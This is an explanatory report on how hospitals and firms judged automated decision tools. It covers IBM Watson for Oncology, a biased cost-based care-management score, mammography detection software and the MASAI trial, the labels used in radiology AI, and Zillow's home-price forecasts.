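The search had no effect on the colours. Watson's recommendations came entirely from its training by MSK's doctors, who had taught it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The papers only supplied background and support, and sometimes they did not fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, said that when he asked about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug he normally used only after such spread. It supported the recommendation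 with a study of patients whose cancer *had* spread, and could not explain why.

STAT's reporters watched three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. The group discussed, among other questions, what it should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision," the radiation oncologist said. The group still had to give each option a colour rating. It based the ratings on what MSK's doctors preferred, and the training did not take into account whether earlier patients had lived longer on one treatment than another.

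Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that MSK's specialists had treated thousands of patients, and that doctors who rarely saw a given cancer should benefit from that experience. A hospital might well want to pay for a specialist opinion from MSK, but IBM was selling more than that. One of its sales representatives spoke of finding "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, denied that MSK's role caused any bias, citing "the sheer amount of data". IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

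Some customers believed the more ambitious claims about Watson. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the product, thought it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and on what had worked best. They could have found out they were wrong without a statistical test, by asking who decided which treatments appeared in green.

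### Training on invented patients

A year later, STAT obtained parts of two presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that customers and IBM's medical specialists had found multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect advice. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

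Norden largely blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, patients they had made up with IBM's engineers. The number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed. Even 635 is not many, because four stages of disease, three levels of fitness, three lines of treatment and five possible mutation results already make 180 combinations, which leaves three or four cases for each.

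MSK gave a reasonable defence of using invented cases. It had started with real patients' records in 2014, but cancer treatment changes quickly and older records show outdated treatments. Invented cases could also cover options that MSK's own patients had rarely received. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who works on medical data, wanted evidence that the invented patients resembled real ones. Even if they did, the cases could teach Watson only what the doctors would prescribe. They contained no information about whether the treatments worked, because invented patients have no outcomes.

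IBM kept giving the public a different account. In 2018 John Kelly, the executive responsible for Watson, said the system had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

MSK said it believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. The presentations did not mention any harm to patients. IBM told Morris (2018) that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" and pointed to 11 software releases over the previous year, which had added national treatment guidelines. The presentations were a year old by then, but hospitals were using the product to treat patients when Norden gave them, and IBM had not told the public about the problems.

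### What agreement with doctors can show

The evidence IBM offered hospitals was mostly concordance studies, which measured how often Watson's advice matched the doctors' decision. In 2017 these studies existed only as conference abstracts, and all but one were run by a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Norden told his colleagues that IBM had designed the studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

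Concordance depends partly on which colours count as agreement. Suppose ten patients each have six possible treatments, and Watson marks one green, two orange and three red. The tumour board, a group of specialists who decide each patient's treatment, picks the green option for four patients, an orange one for four and a red one for two. Concordance is 40% if only green counts and 80% if orange counts too. Counting orange also makes agreement by chance more likely. If Watson assigned its colours at random, the board's choice would be green 17% of the time, and green or orange 50% of the time.

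Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. Many of them counted both colours. These are some of the results, in rounded figures:

| Patients | Green | Orange | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 638 with breast cancer, India | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| 69 with colorectal cancer, South Korea | 46% | 41% | 87% |
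| 310 with lung cancer, China | 35% | 51% | 85% |
| 207 with thyroid cancer, South Korea | 77% | under 1% | 77% |
| 1,301 with breast cancer, China | 25% | 44% | 69% |

The reported agreement rate, which counted Watson's orange options as matches, was higher for the Chinese lung cancers than for the Korean thyroid cancers. But Watson's first choice matched the doctors' more than twice as often for the thyroid patients. Counting orange options is defensible because a patient often has more than one acceptable treatment, but a buyer needs to see both figures.

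Even strict agreement with doctors does not show that a tool improves care. Suppose a hospital's doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of every 100 patients. One tool agrees with them in 90 cases and corrects their mistakes in the other 10, so its advice is right for 90 patients. A second tool also agrees in 90 cases but is wrong in the other 10, where the doctors were right, so its advice is right for only 70. Both tools have a concordance of 90%. A third tool that always agreed would score 100% and never change a decision, although it might save time.

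A few studies compared survival. In one Chinese study of 235 people with stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the rest. The advice may not explain this gap, because doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or the disease is advanced, and such patients die sooner whatever the software recommends. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for a colorectal study, in which advanced disease went with both less agreement with Watson and shorter survival. The stomach cancer result held after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but this could only account for factors the researchers had recorded. All 26 studies were retrospective or observational, so none could establish whether following Watson's advice helped patients live longer, as a randomised trial might.

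An American study of 88 breast cancer cases came closer to measuring how Watson affected decisions, by comparing how often oncologists agreed with it before and after they saw its advice. Breast cancer specialists agreed 81% of the time both before and after. Among oncologists who mainly treated blood cancers, agreement rose from 61% to 89%. Doctors working outside their specialty evidently followed the software, which would help patients if MSK's preferences were better than their own. The study could not show whether they were, and the same doctors might have followed bad advice just as readily.

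Norden told his colleagues that sophisticated customers would want prospective evidence that the product improved the quality of care, saved money and kept doctors to treatment guidelines. He said the system as designed was unlikely to do any of these. He also warned that, with the product already on sale, a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor" for the business.

### Why the results ranged from 23% to 96%

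Wu and colleagues report that Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.8% across the 26 studies. The top figure comes from 24 women with ovarian cancer, in a Chinese study that covered seven cancers. The same study found agreement for only 5 of 42 patients with stomach cancer, or 11.9%, which is below the review's stated minimum. Because agreement could vary so much between cancers within a single study, a hospital would have learned little from an average over all patients.

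Some of the disagreement arose from which drugs were available rather than from medical judgement. In another Chinese study, Watson's advice matched the tumour board's for 77% of patients having drug treatment after breast cancer surgery, but for only 27.5% of those whose cancer had spread. In 40.5% of the disagreements in the second group, Watson recommended a class of drugs that was not yet available in China. In another 43.2%, it recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the board wanted a combination.

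Changes in insurance could have an even larger effect. After South Korea's health insurance began to pay for biologic drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, doctors there started to use them. Watson still put older chemotherapy first, and its agreement with the doctors fell from 64.2% to 20.3%. A hospital that had tested the software before the change would have had good reason to test it again. MSK's lead trainer, Mark Kris, admitted that updating was "a struggle". He recalled that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week.

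Agreement also tended to be lower for older patients, whom doctors often treat less aggressively. In the study of 1,301 Chinese women with breast cancer, the odds of agreement on chemotherapy after surgery were about a third as high for those aged 70 or over. Agreement was usually lower for advanced breast and colorectal cancer, but higher for advanced lung cancer.

Different national guidelines also explain part of the spread. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, for example, follows Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. But foreign hospitals could not put every disagreement down to local practice, because Watson did not always match American guidelines either. In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, agreement was 56%, and the doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson's departures from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, the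 main American source. Norden had listed the same fault in his presentation.

### The hospital that tested first

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen compared Watson's advice with their own before the hospital decided whether to buy the system. They agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital did not buy it. Leif Jensen, who directs the centre that includes the oncology department, thought Watson put too much weight on American studies and too little on European and international ones.

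The hospital's unpublished test could not prove that the Danish doctors were right in the 67% of cases where they disagreed with Watson, but it did not have to. If the doctors were going to overrule the software two times out of three, the hospital would be paying up to $1,000 per patient for advice it would mostly ignore. A low concordance is therefore more useful to a buyer than a high one, which leaves open whether the software adds anything. The low figure reveals a mismatch that someone has to explain before the buyer pays.

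In Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), consultants later suggested that hospitals ask vendors for a demonstration on the hospital's own data before fully committing. A company that was helping IBM bring Watson to Dutch hospitals had lost interest in the system's concordance with doctors. Its head of strategy wanted to know whether Watson "will challenge us in our thinking", and he thought it was not yet good enough.

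### The case for buying it anyway

Neither the United States nor South Korea required IBM to run a clinical trial before selling Watson to hospitals. Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have run one. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked STAT. Doctors accept many practices that no randomised trial supports, and he thought it obvious that they should have the best information when making decisions.

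Norden was right that doctors do not wait for a trial of everything they use. Parachutes need no trial because the alternative is almost certain death and anyone can see how they work. Watson ranked treatments that good doctors disagreed about. The better choice might add a few months of life or none, and nobody can see a difference like that without a careful comparison. Norden's argument also assumed that Watson supplied the best information, although his own presentations had called its recommendations "often inaccurate".

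Other adopters had more practical reasons. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, thought that artificial intelligence would spread to every field of medicine and asked, "why don't we just start early?" Gachon's patients sat with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's output. Lee said that patients went home with a packet of treatment options and articles, and that junior doctors could point to survival figures when a senior colleague insisted on a different treatment. Watson could plausibly have provided these benefits even if its first choice of treatment was no better than the doctors'. A hospital could have checked for them with a survey or by recording how often doctors changed their minds during the meeting.

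At Manipal Hospitals in India, S.P. Somashekhar valued Watson's speed. A tumour board of 20 doctors typically studied its cases for a week and then spent an hour discussing them, and for every case it discussed there were five it could not. For most patients, he said, Watson gave the same answer as the board in seconds. Concordance is a relevant measure for this use, because the hospital wanted a substitute for a meeting it had no time to hold. But the hospital would still need to know for which patients Watson's answer would differ from the board's, since they were the ones who needed the meeting.

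UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had the strongest case for adopting Watson early, because it had no cancer specialists. Generalists there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The manager who described the benefits worked for the hospital's majority owner, but his reasoning was sound. Without Watson, these patients would have relied on a doctor with little or no cancer training, and the preferences of IBM's partner, MSK, were probably an improvement on that. However, MSK relied on the treating doctor's judgement as the safeguard against bad advice, and a generalist would be less likely than an oncologist to question an unsuitable drug.

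### What became of the product

By the summer of 2018, IBM counted 230 hospitals using Watson for Oncology, which covered 13 cancers. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) put the number of patients at more than 84,000. The product still had defenders, including the doctor Joel Selanikio, who argued in *The Shaming of Watson* that it was solving problems and getting better every year. A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM privately, "We bought it for marketing", and said the hospital could not use it for most cases.

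To fix the system, Norden had proposed that IBM either train it on more cases, with a statistician setting the minimum number, or start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and show MSK's preferences separately. He left IBM in August 2017 for Cota, a company that compares cancer patients with a database of how doctors treated earlier ones. IBM was already developing a joint product with Cota, and MSK hired Cota that November to help analyse its historical patient records.

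Watson Health was shrinking by then. Healthcare Dive reported layoffs in 2018 and cuts to a separate line of hospital software, which the company blamed partly on weak demand. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

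## Can a tool pass its tests and still be wrong for the job?

A hospital can confirm a vendor's accuracy figures and still buy the wrong tool, because the tool may accurately predict something other than what the hospital wants to predict. This happened with a score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score accurately predicted what patients would cost, but the hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed help.

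### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals rely on software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. One of the most widely used products was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

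*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. For patients above the 55th, the software prompted their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them. The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race.

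| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so a hospital that compared predicted with actual spending would have found little wrong. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap was not just due to how doctors recorded diagnoses.

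The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

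In an invented example, two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other seldom does and will cost $8,200. A perfect cost model predicts both figures. If a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000, it takes the first patient and turns away the second, who has to get sicker before she qualifies. Improving the model's accuracy would not help her, because the developer built it to predict cost and its prediction of $8,200 is already correct.

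To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports often repeated the 46.5% figure, but the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not have been available to any software in advance.

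### What changed with the label

Three new models give a better guide to what a hospital could have achieved. The researchers trained them on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

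| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for about 40% more of the illness and about a quarter less of the spending. The model that predicted chronic conditions would have looked the worst on a fact sheet that reported only how well each model found expensive patients.

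The manufacturer had reasons to choose cost. Insurance claims record it completely, sicker people generally cost more, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, including this one, it scored them on how well they predicted cost. Even a careful buyer who looked for an outside comparison would therefore have found one that measured the wrong thing.

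Even a hospital that cared only about savings had reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label, because it is closer to what care-management programmes can change. These programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

None of the three labels measures who would benefit most from the programme. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, but some of these patients may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. To find out who benefits most, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

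### How the manufacturer responded

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

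The company was more defensive in public. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes UnitedHealth as saying that the model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". New York's financial and health regulators had told the company in a letter on 25 October 2019 to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that Optum appreciated the research but called its conclusion "misleading". The company argued that hospitals were meant to combine the cost score with other information, above all the doctor's expertise.

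The hospital's enrolment data provide a test of that argument. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health, 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the gap, although administrative rules they did not control also affected enrolment.

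Going back to unaided judgement might not have been fairer, though. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that researchers should always compare biased software with the human decisions it would replace. In unpublished analyses of public health, criminal justice and education, his team found that the software was biased, but less so than the people.

### Why more of the same testing would not have helped

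Internal, external and local validation and silent trials all score a tool against a label. If they all use the developer's label, none of them will detect a fault in it. A hospital could have run the care-management score silently for a year, compared predicted with actual costs for Black and White patients separately, and approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) similarly argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

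Developers tend to use labels already recorded for another purpose, such as insurance claims for the care-management score or billing codes for sepsis. To catch a bad label, a buyer has to compare the tool's output with a different measure that is closer to the purpose of the purchase. For the care-management score, that meant counting chronic conditions at each level of the score, for each group of patients. This check requires only the scores and the hospital's own records, not the software's code.

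Finding the least biased label may not require data on many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels, and identified the least biased using data on 1,024 patients. The buyer still has to suspect the label and have a better measure to compare it with. Obermeyer told *Nature* that rerunning the software with another variable is easy, and that the hard part is deciding which variable to use.

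### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening software can be tested against a much better label, because a biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer. Hospitals still adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) software that found cancers in tests but did little to improve the accuracy of screening. CAD marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. The radiologist first reads the image without the marks, then looks at them and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

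According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of US mammograms by 2008. Because hospitals were paid for each use, they could recover their costs whether or not the software helped them find more cancers.

The early evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) was encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009) describes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers, and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. In another study, by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists found 41 cancers without help and 49 with CAD, an increase of 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

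Results from everyday practice were worse. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community mammography centres across the United States between 1998 and 2002. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, they found that radiologists' overall accuracy, measured by AUROC, was lower with CAD. A second study, published in 2011, found that CAD led to more recalls without raising sensitivity or helping radiologists find invasive tumours when they were smaller or at an earlier stage. The Fenton study was observational, so other differences between centres may explain part of its result, but neither study found the improvement that the early tests had suggested.

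### Why CAD looked better in tests

In a reader study, radiologists interpret a prepared set of images with and without the software. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports one in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women who had received a negative result and later turned out to have cancer. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 17% to 24%.

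Across all the readings, CAD led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each extra correct one. But a quarter of the cases in the set were cancers, while in ordinary screening perhaps 7 women in 1,000 have cancer. There, the same changes in sensitivity and false-recall rate would find 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women and cause about 70 more false recalls, or roughly 100 for each extra cancer. The true ratio would differ, because these 31 cancers were unusually hard to see, but any prepared set with so many cancers understates how many false recalls ordinary screening would produce for each extra cancer found.

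The early estimates also assumed that radiologists would act on the correct marks. CAD can prevent 77% of misses only if they accept every mark on a missed cancer, and most marks are false. In the 2003 study, the software placed an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks they saw. Someone who dismisses marks that often will probably dismiss some correct ones too. Reader studies may understate this problem, because participants know that the set contains many cancers and that no real patient depends on their answer.

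CAD had a more modest use as a substitute for a second radiologist. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (2019) cites a systematic review that found no difference in sensitivity between two radiologists and one radiologist with CAD. Where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, replacing one with CAD could save a lot of expert time. A hospital that already used one reader and bought CAD to find more cancers benefited only if the extra detections justified the extra recalls.

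### A trial of newer software

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether newer mammography software could replace a second radiologist's reading, and followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of these arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022.

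The researchers planned to publish the results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the first, a safety analysis of 80,033 women, which showed that radiologists with AI found at least as many cancers and had the same rate of false positives, 1.5%. The main result had to wait for interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that result, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) gives the detection rates:

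| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than the standard method, with "much worse" defined as 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so the trial gave a direct answer to screening services that wanted to save time without missing more cancers.

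The higher sensitivity should be interpreted with more caution. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sensitivity rises whether or not finding the cancer helped the woman. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization* paper considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but they present these counts as descriptive only. The published results do not show whether fewer women died.

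A buyer would also have to check whether its own use matches the trial's. The saving came from replacing many second readings, so a hospital with one radiologist per mammogram could not expect it. The trial also used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version. So an upgrade can do better on cancers that radiologists already find without flagging more of those they miss.

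### When the label is an expert's opinion

The MASAI researchers could wait two years to see which women developed cancer. For many other decisions in radiology, no later event shows who was right, so developers use experts' opinions as the label. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed a large US hospital as it evaluated five AI tools under these conditions. They spent 11 months in its radiology department in 2019, observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. Most of the managers who assessed the tools were practising radiologists.

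These managers began with the AUROC, which radiologists have used for decades to judge new equipment. They also asked who had labelled the data, and trusted labels from experienced specialists more than those from novices. All five tools looked good enough to try, so the hospital tested them on its own cases, using answers from its own experts.

| Tool | Reported AUROC | Developer's label | Hospital's label in the trial |
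|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (a similar measure) | One expert's outline, revised and approved by another | One radiologist's outline |
| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One radiologist's diagnosis |
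| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis |

None of the tools met expectations. One manager said of the brain tumour tool, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." Lebovitz and colleagues rely mainly on what managers said and did, so their study is better evidence of how the hospital reasoned than of how inaccurate each tool was.

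When the managers looked for causes, they found that the tools worked from much less information than a radiologist does. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and nothing about the patient's history. The mammogram tool's developers wanted people and software to see the same images, so they compared the tool with radiologists who had not looked at the women's earlier mammograms. Radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice. The tool's reported advantage of 0.11 in AUROC therefore came from a comparison in which the radiologists could not work as they normally do.

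Some labels depended on conventions. Radiologists estimate a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray with a medical atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases. A tool trained with one atlas can disagree with doctors who use another without either being wrong. For the chest tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the software moved up the queue. They were deciding which patients should go first, and they could not have settled that by measuring accuracy.

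### How far an expert label can be trusted

The managers then began to doubt the labels they were using, which came from radiologists' opinions. Radiologists often disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings, and diagnostic errors affect 10% to 20% of cases. As with Watson's concordance, a tool tested against a radiologist's opinion therefore scores lower whenever the tool is right and the radiologist is wrong.

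A hospital can measure part of this problem by having two radiologists label the same cases separately. A tool that agrees with each of them 80% of the time performs much like another radiologist if they also agree with each other 80% of the time, but it has a problem if they agree with each other 98% of the time. One manager who was testing the bone age tool admitted that she did not know how often the department's experts agreed, so she could not tell whether the tool's disagreements with them were a problem.

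Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels based on experts' answers leave out the practical skill experts use to reach them, such as comparing earlier images or weighing a patient's history. This applies more to the bone age, chest and brain tumour tools than to the two breast tools, whose developers had used biopsies or follow-up. The hospital tested the breast tools mostly against one radiologist's opinion. Its test was closer to its own practice but used weaker labels, so some of the errors it attributed to the tools may have been the radiologist's. The developers' labels weren't perfect either. If the mammogram tool's developers counted every woman without a positive biopsy within 120 days as healthy, they would have missed any cancer that nobody had yet suspected.

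In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to look beyond performance reports and find out what a tool's developers treated as the truth. For the care-management score, that was next year's spending, a choice a hospital could have questioned without any statistics.

The hospital moved ahead with three of the five tools while it still had no clear measure of their accuracy. The managers judged them by how serious an error would be and how good the current method was. They considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that almost anything would be an improvement, and they hoped the bone age tool would make an uncertain method more consistent. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so the managers could tolerate false alarms as long as it did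 not push urgent patients down the queue.

They also hoped the bone age and brain tumour tools would save time. They had not measured this in the trials, although it would have been easier to measure than accuracy. The ultrasound tool seemed to slow radiologists down, because they had to draw boxes around each suspicious area. The future of the ultrasound and mammogram tools remained uncertain, even though these were the two tools whose accuracy the hospital could have checked against biopsies and longer follow-up.

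## Did firms make the same mistakes outside medicine?

Firms outside medicine have misjudged automated advisers in similar ways. The property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes it had bought using its own price forecasts. An investor in Hong Kong lost about $22 million after seeing a trading system's simulated profits. Employers have bought hiring tests from companies that published little evidence that the tests worked.

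### How a price estimate became an offer

Zillow publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's sale price, to inform visitors to its website. Someone browsing the site loses nothing if the estimate is 4% too high. In 2018 the company launched Zillow Offers, which bought and resold homes, and in 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some homes. The same 4% error could then cost Zillow $12,000 on a $300,000 home.

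The task had also changed. The Zestimate describes what a home is worth now, but Zillow had to renovate each home and find a buyer before it got its money back. Chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). Because Zillow planned to sell within months, it was less able to wait out a bad market than most owners, since the average American stays in a home for more than ten years.

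On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group (2021) said it had tested its forecasting on historical data and in countless simulations. It aimed for a return on homes within 2% of breaking even. It made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The second-quarter profit was also a forecasting error, and a sign that the forecasts were less reliable than the simulations had suggested.

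Zillow was buying homes quickly by then. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow's accounts show $3.76 billion of inventory at the end of September, up from $0.49 billion at the start of the year.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, or about 7.5% of their cost, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

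### Why the average error was the wrong figure

A tool can be right on average across all homes and still lose money on the homes a firm buys. Suppose it values 200 homes, each really worth $300,000, and the firm offers every owner the estimated price. Owners are more likely to accept a high offer than a low one:

| Offer | Owners who get it | Owners who accept | Overpayment per home |
|---|---|---|---|
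| $280,000 | 40 | 1 | −$20,000 |
| $290,000 | 40 | 2 | −$10,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | 4 | $0 |
| $310,000 | 40 | 6 | $10,000 |
| $320,000 | 40 | 7 | $20,000 |

The errors cancel out across the 200 homes, but on the 20 the firm buys, it overpays by an average of $8,000, or 2.7%, which is more than the 2% Zillow allowed itself.

Economists call this adverse selection. Owners may know about problems missing from the data, such as a damp basement or noisy neighbours, and they can get a second valuation from an estate agent. The firm could lower every offer by $8,000, but it would buy fewer homes, and owners would still be most likely to accept the offers that were too high. To measure the problem, the firm has to calculate its error on accepted offers alone. Zillow could have done this with the homes it had bought and resold since 2018.

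Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so selection could have had a large effect, but Barton did not mention it when he explained the closure. He blamed the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices, which had made the forecasts wrong in both directions. His explanation fits the figures better, because selection alone would steadily lower returns, whereas Zillow went from a large profit to a large loss. A forecast that is wrong about the whole market misprices every home in the same direction, so buying more homes does not average out the error.

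The two problems can also make each other worse. When the market cools but the offers stay high, more owners accept, so the firm buys the most homes just when it is overpaying. Zillow also had trouble finding enough workers for renovations, so it held homes longer and had to rely on forecasts further into the future.

Barton told investors it would be "naive" to assume that such disruptions would not happen again, so Zillow closed the service instead of treating these events as exceptional and adjusting its models. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's other reason, that the service would be consistently profitable only at a scale that put too much capital at risk. Zillow Group later reported that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected, so its forecast at the time of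 the closure had also been wrong, this time too low.

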